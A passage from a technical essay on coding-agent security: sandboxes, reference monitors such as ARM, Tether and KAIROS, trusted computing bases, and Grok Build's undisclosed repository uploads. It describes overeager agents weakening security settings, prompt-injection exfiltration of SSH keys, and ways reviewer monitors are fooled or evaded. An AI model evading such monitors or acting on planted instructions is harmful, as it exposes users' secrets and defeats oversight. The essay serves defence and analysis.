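| Commands can write to | The project and temporary folders, except protected paths | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds, except protected paths |
| Commands can read | Files almost anywhere | Most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials |
| Network | Off | Through a local proxy, with a list of allowed sites that starts empty |
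| Windows without a Linux layer | OpenAI's own sandbox | No sandbox |

With Claude Code's default settings, an approved `npm test` can read the SSH key and send it away, and the operating system won't stop either step. With the sandbox on, the script can still read the key, but its connection has to go through the proxy. If a command tries to reach a site that isn't on the list, the permission mode determines what happens.

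The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead, so a user who blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder needs a second rule, in a different part of the settings, to block the Read tool. Someone who sets only one of the two rules could easily believe the folder is private.

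Hooks, local MCP servers and the add-ons called mods run with the user's full access. Commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, which often contain passwords for other services, unless the user sets an option to remove them.

Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. The user can exclude particular commands, and Claude can ask to retry a command without the sandbox unless a strict mode is on. In auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands can run without the user's approval. This is a reasonable tradeoff only if the sandbox's limits are tight and keep commands from reading private files.

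Anthropic builds the sandbox on its own open-source package, so users can read the code that sets the limits, even though the harness that controls when the sandbox is used is closed source.

### Moving the monitor out of the harness

Both sandboxes still depend on the harness to choose the limits and to start each command inside the sandbox. If the harness passes the wrong limits, the operating system enforces them. Researchers have tried moving more of the monitor out of the harness.

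The smallest step is to put a proxy between the agent and its tools. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents one called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which evaluates each tool call before it runs and each result before the model receives it. ARM keeps a graph of where data came from and ranks sources in five levels of trust, with the operator's instructions at the top and tools' descriptions of themselves at the bottom. Data from several sources gets the lowest rank among them. ARM applies fixed rules to this graph without using a language model.

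The graph also includes refused calls, which is the new idea in the paper. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores password hashes. The monitor refuses, but the wording of the refusal reveals that the file exists. The agent then emails that fact to the attacker. The email contains no protected data, so a monitor that tracks only data wouldn't flag it. ARM treats the next call after a refusal as possibly influenced by that refusal. ARM can't determine whether the model used the information, so it will sometimes flag harmless calls.

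Chinaei tested ARM on three attack scenarios. ARM blocked all three, taking less than a millisecond per decision, and a simpler tracker missed all three. Because the scenarios were chosen to expose a particular weakness, they show that the idea works but not how often ARM would stop attacks in ordinary use. ARM also has the same blind spot as the harness, because its proxy receives the same single line of text when the agent runs `npm test`.

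Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It translates what it recorded into a short list of actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and checks them against the user's policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

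Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. A rule based only on the command's text would have to allow both or refuse both.

The policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, so its author can prove, for example, that no sequence of permitted actions leads to network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof covers the policy but assumes that system requests are translated into actions correctly. The researchers tested the translation by fuzzing, or running it on large numbers of generated inputs, which provides good evidence but is weaker than a proof. Where the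 data flow is unclear, Tether assumes the worst case, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing the contents of the first.

The researchers tested one policy on two sets of coding tasks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones in total. Among the runs whose actions Tether could trace fully, it blocked every attack. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The 100% block rate excludes attacks that work through databases or background services, which Tether can block outright but can't follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, which would probably include an agent writing bad code into a file it is supposed to edit.

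The third design treats the harness as untrusted. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) places the whole agent, including the harness, in a small virtual machine and runs the monitor outside it, on the host. (This system is unrelated to the unreleased Claude Code feature of the same name.) The agent needs no modification and can be closed source. Every action it takes on the project folder or the network passes through the monitor as a file operation or a network request, whether it began in a tool call, a script or the harness's own code.

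KAIROS can release an action, refuse it or hold it. Suppose a setup guide from the web tells the agent to install a script that Git will run before each commit. KAIROS can't yet determine whether this is ordinary practice or an attack, so it holds the change and lets the agent continue on a temporary copy. If the script then tries to send out a private key during the next commit, the rules block that request, and the attempt is good reason to discard the script too. KAIROS has to decide immediately on requests that can't wait, such as fetching a page the agent needs for its next step.

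On AgentDojo, a standard test with 629 cases of planted instructions, 47.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.7% succeeded with KAIROS. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without a defence. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against a rival system, CaMeL, but the agent completed just 38.0% of harmless tasks with it. When an attacker rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds to get past KAIROS, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. On a test with more open-ended work, KAIROS cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks that the agent finished under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%.

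These figures measure the monitor's decisions more than its position. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine to put a boundary around. Instead, the researchers connected KAIROS through an adapter that gave it the name and arguments of each tool call, which is more information than it would get from raw file and network operations. They ran each configuration once. They did time the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request, too little for anyone using a coding agent to notice.

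Individual users can already apply a simpler version of the same approach. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes, which Willison released in November, that make Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi run every command in a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can reach only the folders and sites the user allows. In the `npm test` example, the script would find no SSH key unless the user had shared the folder that contains it. This follows least privilege more closely than either vendor's default does. However, the sandbox restricts only the commands, so the harness itself keeps whatever access it had.

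Each of these monitors counts as tamperproof only under certain assumptions.

| Monitor | What it examines when the agent runs `npm test` | Assumptions under which it is tamperproof |
|---|---|---|
| Check inside the harness | One line of text | No command can change the harness or its settings, and the vendor doesn't weaken the check |
| ARM | One tool call, with the history of the data in it | The attacker can't modify the agent's code, ARM or the operator's instructions, and the agent acts only through tool calls |
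| Tether | The script's file and network operations | The attacker can't alter the monitor or its rules, and nothing escapes through a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox |
| KAIROS | File operations on the project folder and all network requests | The host and the monitor work correctly, nothing escapes from the virtual machine, and the model's provider doesn't help the attacker |

KAIROS's last assumption is a serious one for user-side oversight. The monitor decrypts and logs traffic to the model's provider but always lets it through, because the agent can't work without it. With Codex or Claude Code, the provider is normally also the harness vendor. KAIROS could hold a request from the harness that sent data to an unfamiliar server, but if the harness put the same data in a request to the model, the monitor would let it through and the user could only find it in the log afterwards. Hempel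 and colleagues point out that running the model inside the virtual machine removes the problem, but a user would have to give up the vendor's hosted models.

### Rules, intentions and a second model

Even a perfectly placed monitor needs rules for what to allow. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a project. The agent deletes a folder of temporary files, which is what the user wanted, and then a folder with the only copy of some experimental results. Both deletions are inside the project folder, so a rule that permits one will usually permit the other. Hempel and colleagues concede that a user's intent "can rarely be fully specified in advance".

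Their experiments also show how much relying on rules alone limits the agent. In one configuration, KAIROS refused every action that its rules couldn't justify. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, half as many as with the full system, so few people would keep such a monitor switched on.

Harnesses have traditionally filled the gap by asking the user, who does know what they meant. But users get tired of being asked. Trębacz and colleagues report that people approve commands they don't fully understand, write rules that are far too broad, or switch to full access and lose the sandbox. So a control that looks strict can leave users less safe.

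The newer approach is to have a second model review the actions, as in Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Commands still run inside the sandbox by default. When the main agent asks to go beyond it, the request goes to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a shortened transcript and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the main agent to find a safer approach or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, Codex stops the turn. If the review hits an error or times out, the action doesn't run.

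Using a reviewer instead of manual approval reduces interruptions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer approved 713 of those actions and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

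Its errors are harder to judge. OpenAI's researchers measured how often the reviewer refused actions that it should have refused, mostly in artificial cases, because real internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones:

- It caught 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.
- It caught 99.3% of attacks through planted instructions that aimed to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. With deletion and data tampering included, the figure fell to 90.2%, though the researchers consider most of the extra misses not serious enough to block.
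- It refused at least one action in 96.1% of the runs in a hard monitoring benchmark.

The reviewer missed about one in ten overeager actions, which are accidents rather than attacks designed to fool it. The test used GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting, and the researchers say stronger models did better, so a reviewer built on a late-2026 model may well miss fewer. OpenAI was also testing its own product.

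The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved themselves. It may have been right not to approve some of the other 0.9%, since a tired user may have said yes too quickly. The researchers give no matching figures for people, so it is impossible to tell from these results whether the reviewer catches more or fewer dangerous actions than the users it replaces. The reviewer is very likely an improvement for someone who had been approving everything or running with full access.

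A reviewing model is a poor reference monitor. It runs only when the agent requests permission to act outside the sandbox. An attacker can influence it through the text it reads, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Nobody can analyse a large language model the way Anderson intended. Trębacz and colleagues say much the same, and don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

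The second model is better used where its mistakes can do only limited damage. KAIROS lets it decide only on actions that the rules leave open. It can release those actions but can never override a refusal. On AgentDojo, the rules settled most actions by themselves, releasing 83% of them in harmless runs. Most of the adaptive attacker's remaining successes involved tasks such as "do what this document asks", where the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

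Codex gives its reviewer more power where a mistake could do the most harm, since an approved command runs outside the sandbox. If the agent asks to run `npm test` there, the reviewer starts with the same line of text that the user would have seen. It can open `package.json` and the script, but OpenAI says it rarely makes such checks. The reviewer also offers little protection against a model deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could make a dangerous request look routine, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check commands.

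## Which components the user has to trust

Every monitor in the previous section works only if other components also work. Security engineers call those components the trusted computing base, or TCB. A user needs a full list of them before relying on a monitor.

### What a trusted computing base is

The definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) starts from a security policy, which states what a system must or must not do. A set of components suffices for the policy if the policy holds whenever those components work correctly, even if an attacker controls everything else. A TCB is a minimal set of this kind, so removing any component leaves a set that no longer suffices.

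The term became standard through the Orange Book, which the US Defense Department published in 1983 and reissued as a formal standard in 1985. The book set criteria for rating the security of computer systems and defined the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a system, whether hardware, firmware or software, that together enforce the policy. It said that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right data, such as each person's clearance. Anderson's call for a small monitor became a condition of the two highest ratings, which required manufacturers to keep the TCB simple and leave out code that protection didn't need.

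A component is trusted if the policy depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it works. In early July 2026, everyone who ran Grok Build trusted its upload code in this sense, including the many people who didn't know it existed, but the code was not trustworthy. The aim is therefore to have as few trusted components as possible, and good evidence that each one works.

### Three policies and ten parts

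A TCB always belongs to a particular policy. Consider three that a user of a coding agent might want:

- The write policy: the agent writes only inside the project.
- The file policy: no file leaves the machine unless the agent read it for the task.
- The log policy: the log shows every action.

One way to find which parts of a harness a policy depends on is to check, for each part, whether a fault in that part alone could break the policy. If it could, every possible TCB must include the part, because no set without it would suffice. If it couldn't, the other parts together suffice, so some minimal set of them is a TCB that omits it. The test therefore finds all the parts that every possible TCB contains, but misses those that only some contain.

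The example here is Claude Code with its sandbox on, because Anthropic documents in detail what that sandbox covers. In this example, the user's rules forbid edits outside the project, and no shell command may run outside the sandbox. The model, the project's files and the commands may all be hostile. A faulty part can do its own job badly but can't interfere with the others, an assumption that favors the harness.

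To rely on the write policy, the user has to trust the sandbox launcher, which sets the limits on shell commands. Claude's file tools run outside the sandbox, so the permission rules have to block their forbidden writes. The tool dispatcher could give the rules one file path to check and the edit tool a different one. The settings loader could drop a rule, and the updater could replace all of these components with worse ones. Prompt assembly and the network client matter less. Either could garble a message so that the model requests a forbidden write, or appears to, but the request would still have to pass the checks.

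The file policy needs more exact wording before anyone can test it. Only the model or a person can judge whether the agent read a file "for the task", so the original wording puts the model in the TCB. If a planted instruction persuades the model that the task requires reading an SSH key, the key can go to the model's server even when every part of the harness works correctly. Software could instead enforce a rule that a file may leave only in a request to the model's server, and only after a permitted tool call has read it. The user then has to trust prompt assembly and the network client, because either could add a file that no tool call had read.

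For the log policy, an action is a tool call that the harness carries out on the user's machine. The user has to trust the dispatcher to report each call and the log writer to record it. The user also has to trust the sandbox and the permission rules to protect the log, because it is an ordinary file and an agent that can write to it can delete the line that records what it did. So the log policy depends on nearly everything the write policy depends on. If the vendor's server carries out a tool call, such as a web search, the user also has to trust the server to report it.

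| Part of the harness | Write policy | File policy | Log policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | No | Yes | No |
| Tool dispatcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permission rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox launcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network client | No | Yes | No |
| Updater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings loader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extensions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log writer | No | No | Yes |
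| Screen display | If it asks for approvals | If it asks for approvals | If it asks for approvals |

"Yes" means a fault in that part alone could break the policy. The screen display matters if the user can approve exceptions, because a user who is shown the wrong command can unknowingly approve a different one.

Six of the ten parts are in every column, so a user who cares about only one policy must still trust those six. Extensions are the most surprising of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts some helper programs outside the sandbox, including the command that fills the status line and the one that supplies an API key. A user might copy a status-line script from a stranger's blog to show the current Git branch. That script would run with the user's full access, so it is in the TCB for all three policies.

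Grok Build's uploads belong in the file policy's column. Willison found the upload code in a folder called `upload` in the published source, where one file handles transfers to Google's cloud storage. By July 15, a function for uploading the session's state returned only a fixed error. The upload code alone was enough to break the policy, however well the permission rules and the sandbox worked.

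The assumption that faulty parts can't interfere with one another is false for much of a real harness. Code in the same process can usually reach the same memory, and it always has the same access to files and the network. Claude Code's mods, for example, run inside the program. If a compromised log writer can open a network connection, its "No" in the file column becomes a "Yes". For a harness that runs as one process under the user's account, the cautious reading is "Yes" for every entry in the table.

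### Replacing trust in the harness with a boundary outside it

A policy can have more than one trusted computing base (TCB). For example, part of the file policy is that data may leave the machine only for the model's server. The harness can guarantee this if its network client contacts no other server and its sandbox keeps commands off the network. A user can also run the harness in a virtual machine whose only network connection goes through a proxy, set to refuse every address except the model server's. This part of the policy then holds even if the network client is malicious.

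One minimal set contains the operating system's kernel and most of the harness, while the other contains the kernel, the virtual machine software and the proxy. If the user has both defences, neither the network client nor the proxy can break the policy alone, so the single-fault test flags neither, even though at least one must work. The user can decide which to rely on. A proxy has some advantages because it does one job, can come from someone other than the harness vendor, and doesn't change when the harness updates.

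*Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes running a coding agent called Command Code in a small virtual machine with Docker's sandbox tool. The tool runs agents in "YOLO mode", without permission prompts, because the virtual machine is supposed to contain the damage. A proxy on the host adds the API key to outgoing requests, so the agent never has the key. A compromised harness could still use the key by sending requests through the proxy while it runs, but it couldn't copy the key for use elsewhere.

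Willison considered this arrangement for the external sandboxes described earlier but chose the opposite, with the harness on the host and only its commands in the sandbox. The reasons were that an agent inside a sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and that a boundary around the commands alone is better defined and easier to audit. This protects the harness from the model well, but it does little for a user who distrusts the vendor, because the harness stays in the TCB. A user who distrusts both the model and the vendor would need two boundaries, one around the harness and one around its commands.

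How much an outside boundary can replace depends on whether it has the information the policy refers to, and for the write policy it does. If the virtual machine can reach only the project folder, nothing inside it can write to the user's other files, whatever the updater installs or a remote flag turns on. This removes every "Yes" from that column, and the user relies on the kernel, the virtual machine software and their own choice of folder.

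The user can enforce only part of the file policy. A virtual machine prevents the harness from reading files outside the project, and a proxy with a short list of allowed sites would have blocked Grok Build's uploads to Google's cloud storage. But the proxy has the same gap as KAIROS, because it has to allow requests to the model's server. To distinguish a file the model requested from one the harness added on its own, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and track the whole conversation. Even then, it couldn't determine whether the task required the file.

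Confinement helps least with the log policy, because a boundary can block actions but can't make the harness log accurately. The boundary can keep a separate record, as Willison's prototypes do for network requests. That record would show a connection to a package registry at 14:02, but it might not show which tool call caused it. Users who want the harness's own log to be complete still have to trust the dispatcher, the log writer and whatever protects the file.

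### How much code that is

For the policies that still depend on the harness, the trusted computing base (TCB) is large. In July 2026 Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust in Grok Build and 950,933 in Codex, excluding blank lines and comments. Only about 3% of Grok Build's lines appeared to be copied from other projects. Barbaste and colleagues put Codex at about 1.1 million lines the same month. They warn that such counts depend on the method and indicate only the order of magnitude. They count about 5,000 lines in Mini-SWE-Agent, including everything around its 100-line core.

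If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, Mini-SWE-Agent would take 25 hours, Grok Build about 4,200 hours (two years of full-time work), and Codex closer to two and a half years. The vendor will have published many new versions of the larger harnesses by then. These estimates leave out the libraries that the build downloads and the operating system's kernel, which can run to tens of millions of lines. But users already depend on the kernel for everything else they do, so the harness is the additional code they have to trust.

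Much of this code has little to do with protection. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, consists of its terminal, web and desktop clients and its developer kit. Codex has more than 100,000 lines of code for server connections, plug-ins and a voice feature. Grok Build contains its own program for drawing diagrams in a terminal. None of this code would belong to the TCB for the write policy if it ran where it could do no harm.

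The strictest reading of Anderson's phrase "small enough to be subject to analysis" requires a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification says. In 2009 researchers published such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, and Grok Build is nearly a hundred times as long as seL4. AI tools can now do much of the labour of writing proofs, so the seL4 figure is a poor guide to the effort needed today. But somebody would still have to specify exactly what a correct harness does, and nobody has a precise answer for parts such as prompt assembly.

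A more modest meaning is that a reader can answer a specific question about the code. Large harnesses meet this standard better than you'd expect from their size. Within hours of Grok Build's release, Willison used Claude Code to explore the source and found the system prompt and the remains of the upload feature. Willison also found tools ported from Codex and OpenCode, but wasn't confident of understanding whether or how Grok Build switches between them.

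Security policies are hard to verify because they mostly claim that something can't happen. Finding one upload function is enough to show that a harness can upload files, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every route by which data might leave, including routes through extensions and downloaded libraries. Searching for code that opens network connections is a sensible start, and an AI model can do it quickly, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the search is thorough. The conclusion is stronger when fewer lines of code could break the policy.

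### Making the trusted part smaller

A vendor can reduce the number of lines of code the user has to trust, without removing features, by splitting the program into several processes and giving each only the access it needs. Engineers call this privilege separation. The operating system keeps the processes' memory apart, so a bug in one can't directly change another. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, has worked this way since the early 2000s. A small process keeps full privileges, while a restricted one handles data from anyone who hasn't logged in yet.

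A harness could have one process that holds the API key and connects to the model's server, another that starts commands in the sandbox, and a third that can only add lines to the log. The display and the diagram program could run in a process with no access to files or the network, so a bug in the diagram code could not directly send a file anywhere. If the processes that need access totaled 20,000 lines, the reviewer could read them in 100 hours.

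According to the OpenClaw project, most harnesses aren't built like this. In the usual design, which the project calls "a single trust envelope", one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the shell, and putting a virtual machine around that process leaves all three inside the same boundary. OpenClaw instead separates a trusted gateway, which keeps the credentials, from the untrusted environment where commands run. The project is describing its own product, partly to compare it with a rival, but its criticism of the usual design is sound. The same criticism explains why Docker's tool keeps the API key outside the virtual machine.

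OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In November 2026 it published an account of how it runs persistent agents such as OpenClaw, which stay active for long periods instead of stopping after each request. The setup combines trusted control-plane services with Codex's sandbox, Auto-review, identities for the agents, and monitoring. A control plane decides what may run and with which permissions, while other parts of the system do the work. If the control-plane services run apart from the agent, a command that escapes the sandbox doesn't automatically gain the ability to change the rules. OpenClaw's makers say OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also began separating credentials from execution in 2026.

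Extensions can move out of the TCB in the same way. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives sandboxing an MCP server as an example use of the `codex sandbox` command. Users who start a third-party server this way need to trust its author only with what the sandbox allows.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea much further, proposing a separate security layer that any agent would run on. The harness can reach the model, its tools and its stored memory only through three adapters. The "Agent Kernel" behind these adapters is a local service that holds the agent's private key and signs messages for it, so the agent's own code never handles the key. A remote registry issues each agent's identity.

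When several parties set permissions, AgentKernel allows only what all of them allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

S_dev is what the developer permits, S_ops is what the operator permits, and S_ctx is what the current context permits. If the developer permits reading, writing and network access, the operator permits reading and writing, and the context permits reading and network access, the agent can only read, because that is the only action all three permit. A subagent can never receive more permissions than its parent has.

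Before a tool starts, a guardian process works out which files and addresses the tool may use. It loads that list into the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. The limits apply to the tool and every process it starts, so they would stop the hostile script behind `npm test` from opening a file that isn't on the list.

Zou and colleagues list what is in their trusted computing base (TCB), which few harness vendors do. It consists of the registry, the Agent Kernel, the three adapters, the kernel's eBPF subsystem and the cryptographic functions. They add that narrow adapters don't make the TCB small, because it still includes all the security logic behind them. That logic includes language models that check whether a text or an action looks suspicious.

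Even this list is too short by the definition used here. eBPF runs inside the operating system's kernel, and a fault elsewhere in the kernel could disable it, so the whole kernel belongs on the list. The researchers exclude attacks on the kernel from their analysis, which is a common choice, but the user still depends on it. The registry helps agents from different companies identify one another, but someone using a coding agent alone on a laptop would be adding a remote service to the TCB for little benefit.

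The design also depends on the agent having no other route to the model, tools or storage. Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever installs the system to ensure this, and say the system can run as a separate service or as a library inside the agent's program. The library version is hard to reconcile with their criticism that other code in the same process can bypass the access controls of SmythOS, an agent platform. If the user distrusts the harness, a separate process seems necessary. Zou and colleagues have left machine-checked proofs of their guarantees to later work. eBPF has only limited support on macOS and Windows, where many people use coding agents.

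Privilege separation protects against bugs and outside attackers better than it protects against the vendor. If the vendor's updater installs all the processes, it can replace the trusted ones too, so the updater is still marked "Yes" in every column. To remove the updater from the TCB, the user needs trusted components that it can't change, such as a virtual machine and proxy that the user gets from another supplier and updates separately.

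## What data leaves the machine, and how users can check

With every request, an agent that uses a cloud model has to send the conversation so far to a machine the user doesn't own. A user who doesn't want that needs to run a model on their own hardware.

A harness can also send data that the model doesn't need. Telemetry records how people use the program, such as which tools run and how long they take, and crash reports describe errors. Some harnesses send the vendor copies of the user's work, such as a transcript attached to a bug report or, in Grok Build's case, an archive of the whole project. All of this can go to the same company over encrypted connections, so the user can't easily tell one kind of data from another.

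### Permission to read and permission to send

Permission for a program to read a file on the user's machine is separate from permission to send the file's contents to a particular recipient for a particular purpose. For example, a project's tests might need to read a password from a file called `.env` to connect to a database on the same machine, but nobody outside the machine needs to receive that password.

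In practice, a user who lets a cloud agent read `.env` also lets the model's server receive it. But that doesn't give the vendor permission to put a second copy in long-term storage, and it certainly doesn't cover files the agent never opened.

Permission rules don't restrict what the harness itself sends, which mattered a great deal for Grok Build users in July 2026.

### The Grok Build experiment

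The pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, used the intercepting proxy mitmproxy to record the traffic of Grok Build version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. An intercepting proxy sits between a program and the server, decrypts each request, saves a copy, then encrypts the request again and passes it on. This works only if the program accepts the proxy's certificate in place of the server's, so the researcher added that certificate to the Mac's trusted list, and Grok Build accepted it.

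The researcher also planted markers, which are made-up strings that each appear in only one file. If a marker turns up in the recorded traffic, that file's contents must have left the machine.

In the first test, Grok Build read a `.env` file with fake passwords. The passwords appeared unaltered in a 48,070-byte request to the model, which is expected when a cloud agent reads a file. They also appeared in an archive of the session that Grok Build prepared for a Google Cloud storage area called `grok-code-session-traces`. The fake passwords didn't look like real access keys, so the test doesn't rule out a filter for keys in standard formats.

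Another test used a 12 GB project full of random data that the agent never read. Grok Build sent 196,705 bytes (192 KiB) to the model in five requests and 5,476,083,317 bytes (5.10 GiB) to storage in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, all of which the server accepted. Storage therefore received about 27,839 times as much data as the model, which cereblab rounds to 27,800. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives a lower ratio of 26,000, apparently from dividing rounded sizes.

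The model can't have received these files, because 5 GiB of random data can't be compressed into 192 KB. The uploads also didn't depend on the model's answers. Partway through, the free account reached its usage limit and the server began refusing model requests, but kept accepting uploads.

The prompt from that session wasn't saved, and a large volume of traffic doesn't prove that any particular file was in it. cereblab settled both points with a test on a smaller, real project. It planted a marker in a file and gave the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build uploaded a git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. cereblab ran `git clone` on the captured bundle and recovered 47 files and four commits, including the unread file with its marker intact. The same test on an unrelated project gave the same result.

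Grok Build also sent the repository's old commits, which makes the upload more serious. If a developer commits a password by mistake and later deletes it, the password is still in the old commit.

Grok Build sent the first of these bundles from the machine while the account's "Improve the model" setting was off. The server's reply to Grok Build still contained `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The setting controlled whether the company could train on the data and had no effect on whether Grok Build sent it.

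Telling the agent to open nothing also failed to stop the harness from uploading the project, though the model may well have followed the instruction. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the upload used a channel separate from the model's. In one of cereblab's control runs, the marker from an unread file never appeared in the requests to the model.

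A second user, wetlink, reported similar behaviour in a comment on cereblab's post. On wetlink's machine, an identical copy of the program had logged 339 queued repository uploads from four projects. In one session, the "project" was the user's entire home directory. These logs are weaker evidence than the captured bundles, because a queued upload may not have finished, but they make it very unlikely that the behaviour was a fault on a single computer.

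### What the experiment did not prove

cereblab published a list of gaps alongside the results. The recordings don't show that xAI trained on the data. The 12 GB upload was still running when the recording stopped, so they don't show that a project of that size uploads completely. Logs from three smaller size tests weren't kept. The researcher didn't test files that Git had been told to ignore, or every type of account and combination of settings. The search for documentation of the upload covered only the installation script and quickstart material, so xAI may have described it elsewhere.

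The post also retracts an earlier conclusion that the large uploads failed and that Grok Build deleted the data locally. That conclusion came from `nettop`, a Mac tool that counts each process's network traffic, which had shown less than 1 MB for Grok Build. That figure didn't include the uploads, which a separate process handled, or the data that went straight to Google's servers instead of xAI's.

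Grok Build kept files waiting for upload in a local folder. An early draft took the emptying of that folder as evidence that the uploads had succeeded, but the folder also empties when Grok Build gives up on an upload. The final version relies on requests that the proxy recorded and the server accepted.

### How the company responded

cereblab's findings became public on 12 July. The next day the researcher ran the same version six more times and recorded no uploads to storage, according to The Hacker News. The program hadn't changed, but the server now sent `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`. Another developer saw the first of these values on a different account. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so at that point the company could have turned it back on without an update.

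Users who knew how could also block the uploads themselves. wetlink found that setting `disable_codebase_upload` in Grok Build's local configuration file stopped repository uploads, even when environment variables were set to force them on. wetlink first reported that two other settings, which control the session archives, had no effect, but withdrew the claim because environment variables left over from testing had overridden those settings.

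The company, by then called SpaceXAI, pointed consumers to the `/privacy` command. cereblab tested it and found that it changes how long the company keeps data but doesn't stop any from being sent. A user who runs it therefore has to trust the company to discard what it receives.

In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely quotes Elon Musk as saying that keeping "some amount of data" helps with debugging and that the company always respects privacy settings. Gergely objects that neither passwords nor Git history are useful for debugging. That objection may be slightly too strong, since a copy of a project can help an engineer reproduce a fault. But debugging hardly explains why Grok Build sent a project's full history by default, without asking, in a session where the agent only had to reply "OK".

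The company gave a fuller statement when it released the source code on 15 July. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes it at length. SpaceXAI said it had always respected zero data retention, which means storing none of a customer's data and which enterprise customers had by default. It acknowledged that retention had been on by default for everyone else during the early beta, and said it had turned this off from 12 July. It also said all users had always been able to disable uploads and the program had followed their choice. This could be true of the configuration file settings, but it was not true of "Improve the model", where most people would have looked.

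Musk promised that all data uploaded up to then would be "completely and utterly deleted". The July statement refers to "all retained data deleted" in one sentence, but another sentence says the company is still deleting it. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* notes that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion. According to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*, the company had also not published how many users were affected, how long it had kept the data or whether it would notify anyone. Deletion doesn't help if somebody has already copied passwords or keys, so it would be safer for anyone who used Grok Build in this period to replace any that were in their projects or the projects' history.

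### What Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI send

Grok Build's upload seems to have been unusual. The Hacker News reports that cereblab compared the tool with three rivals and found that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage limit before finishing.

In October 2026 The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by AI models, repeated the "read nothing" test on newer versions of the same three harnesses. It ran each one three times with default settings and found no planted markers or git bundles. This is reassuring about automatic uploads of the kind Grok Build made, but much less so about long working sessions, because all nine runs used the same prompt on the same machine.

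All three harnesses send some data besides model requests. Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, says Claude Code sends usage metrics to Anthropic and error reports to Sentry, an outside company. Anthropic says the metrics contain no code or file paths. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it also sends the site's name to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist. It makes this check even if the user gets the model from another company, such as Amazon.

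Anthropic receives larger copies when the user agrees to send them. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. After some sessions, Claude Code also asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. If the user says yes, it uploads the conversation, any subagent conversations and the raw session log. It removes text that matches known key formats but leaves source code and file contents unchanged. A user who answers quickly may not realise how much they are sharing.

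Codex sends what OpenAI calls "anonymous usage and health data" by default. A metric may record that the shell tool ran and whether it succeeded, but OpenAI says it doesn't include the command. Codex can also export much more detailed events, including snippets of tool output, to a server that the user or employer chooses. That export is off by default and has a separate setting from OpenAI's metrics.

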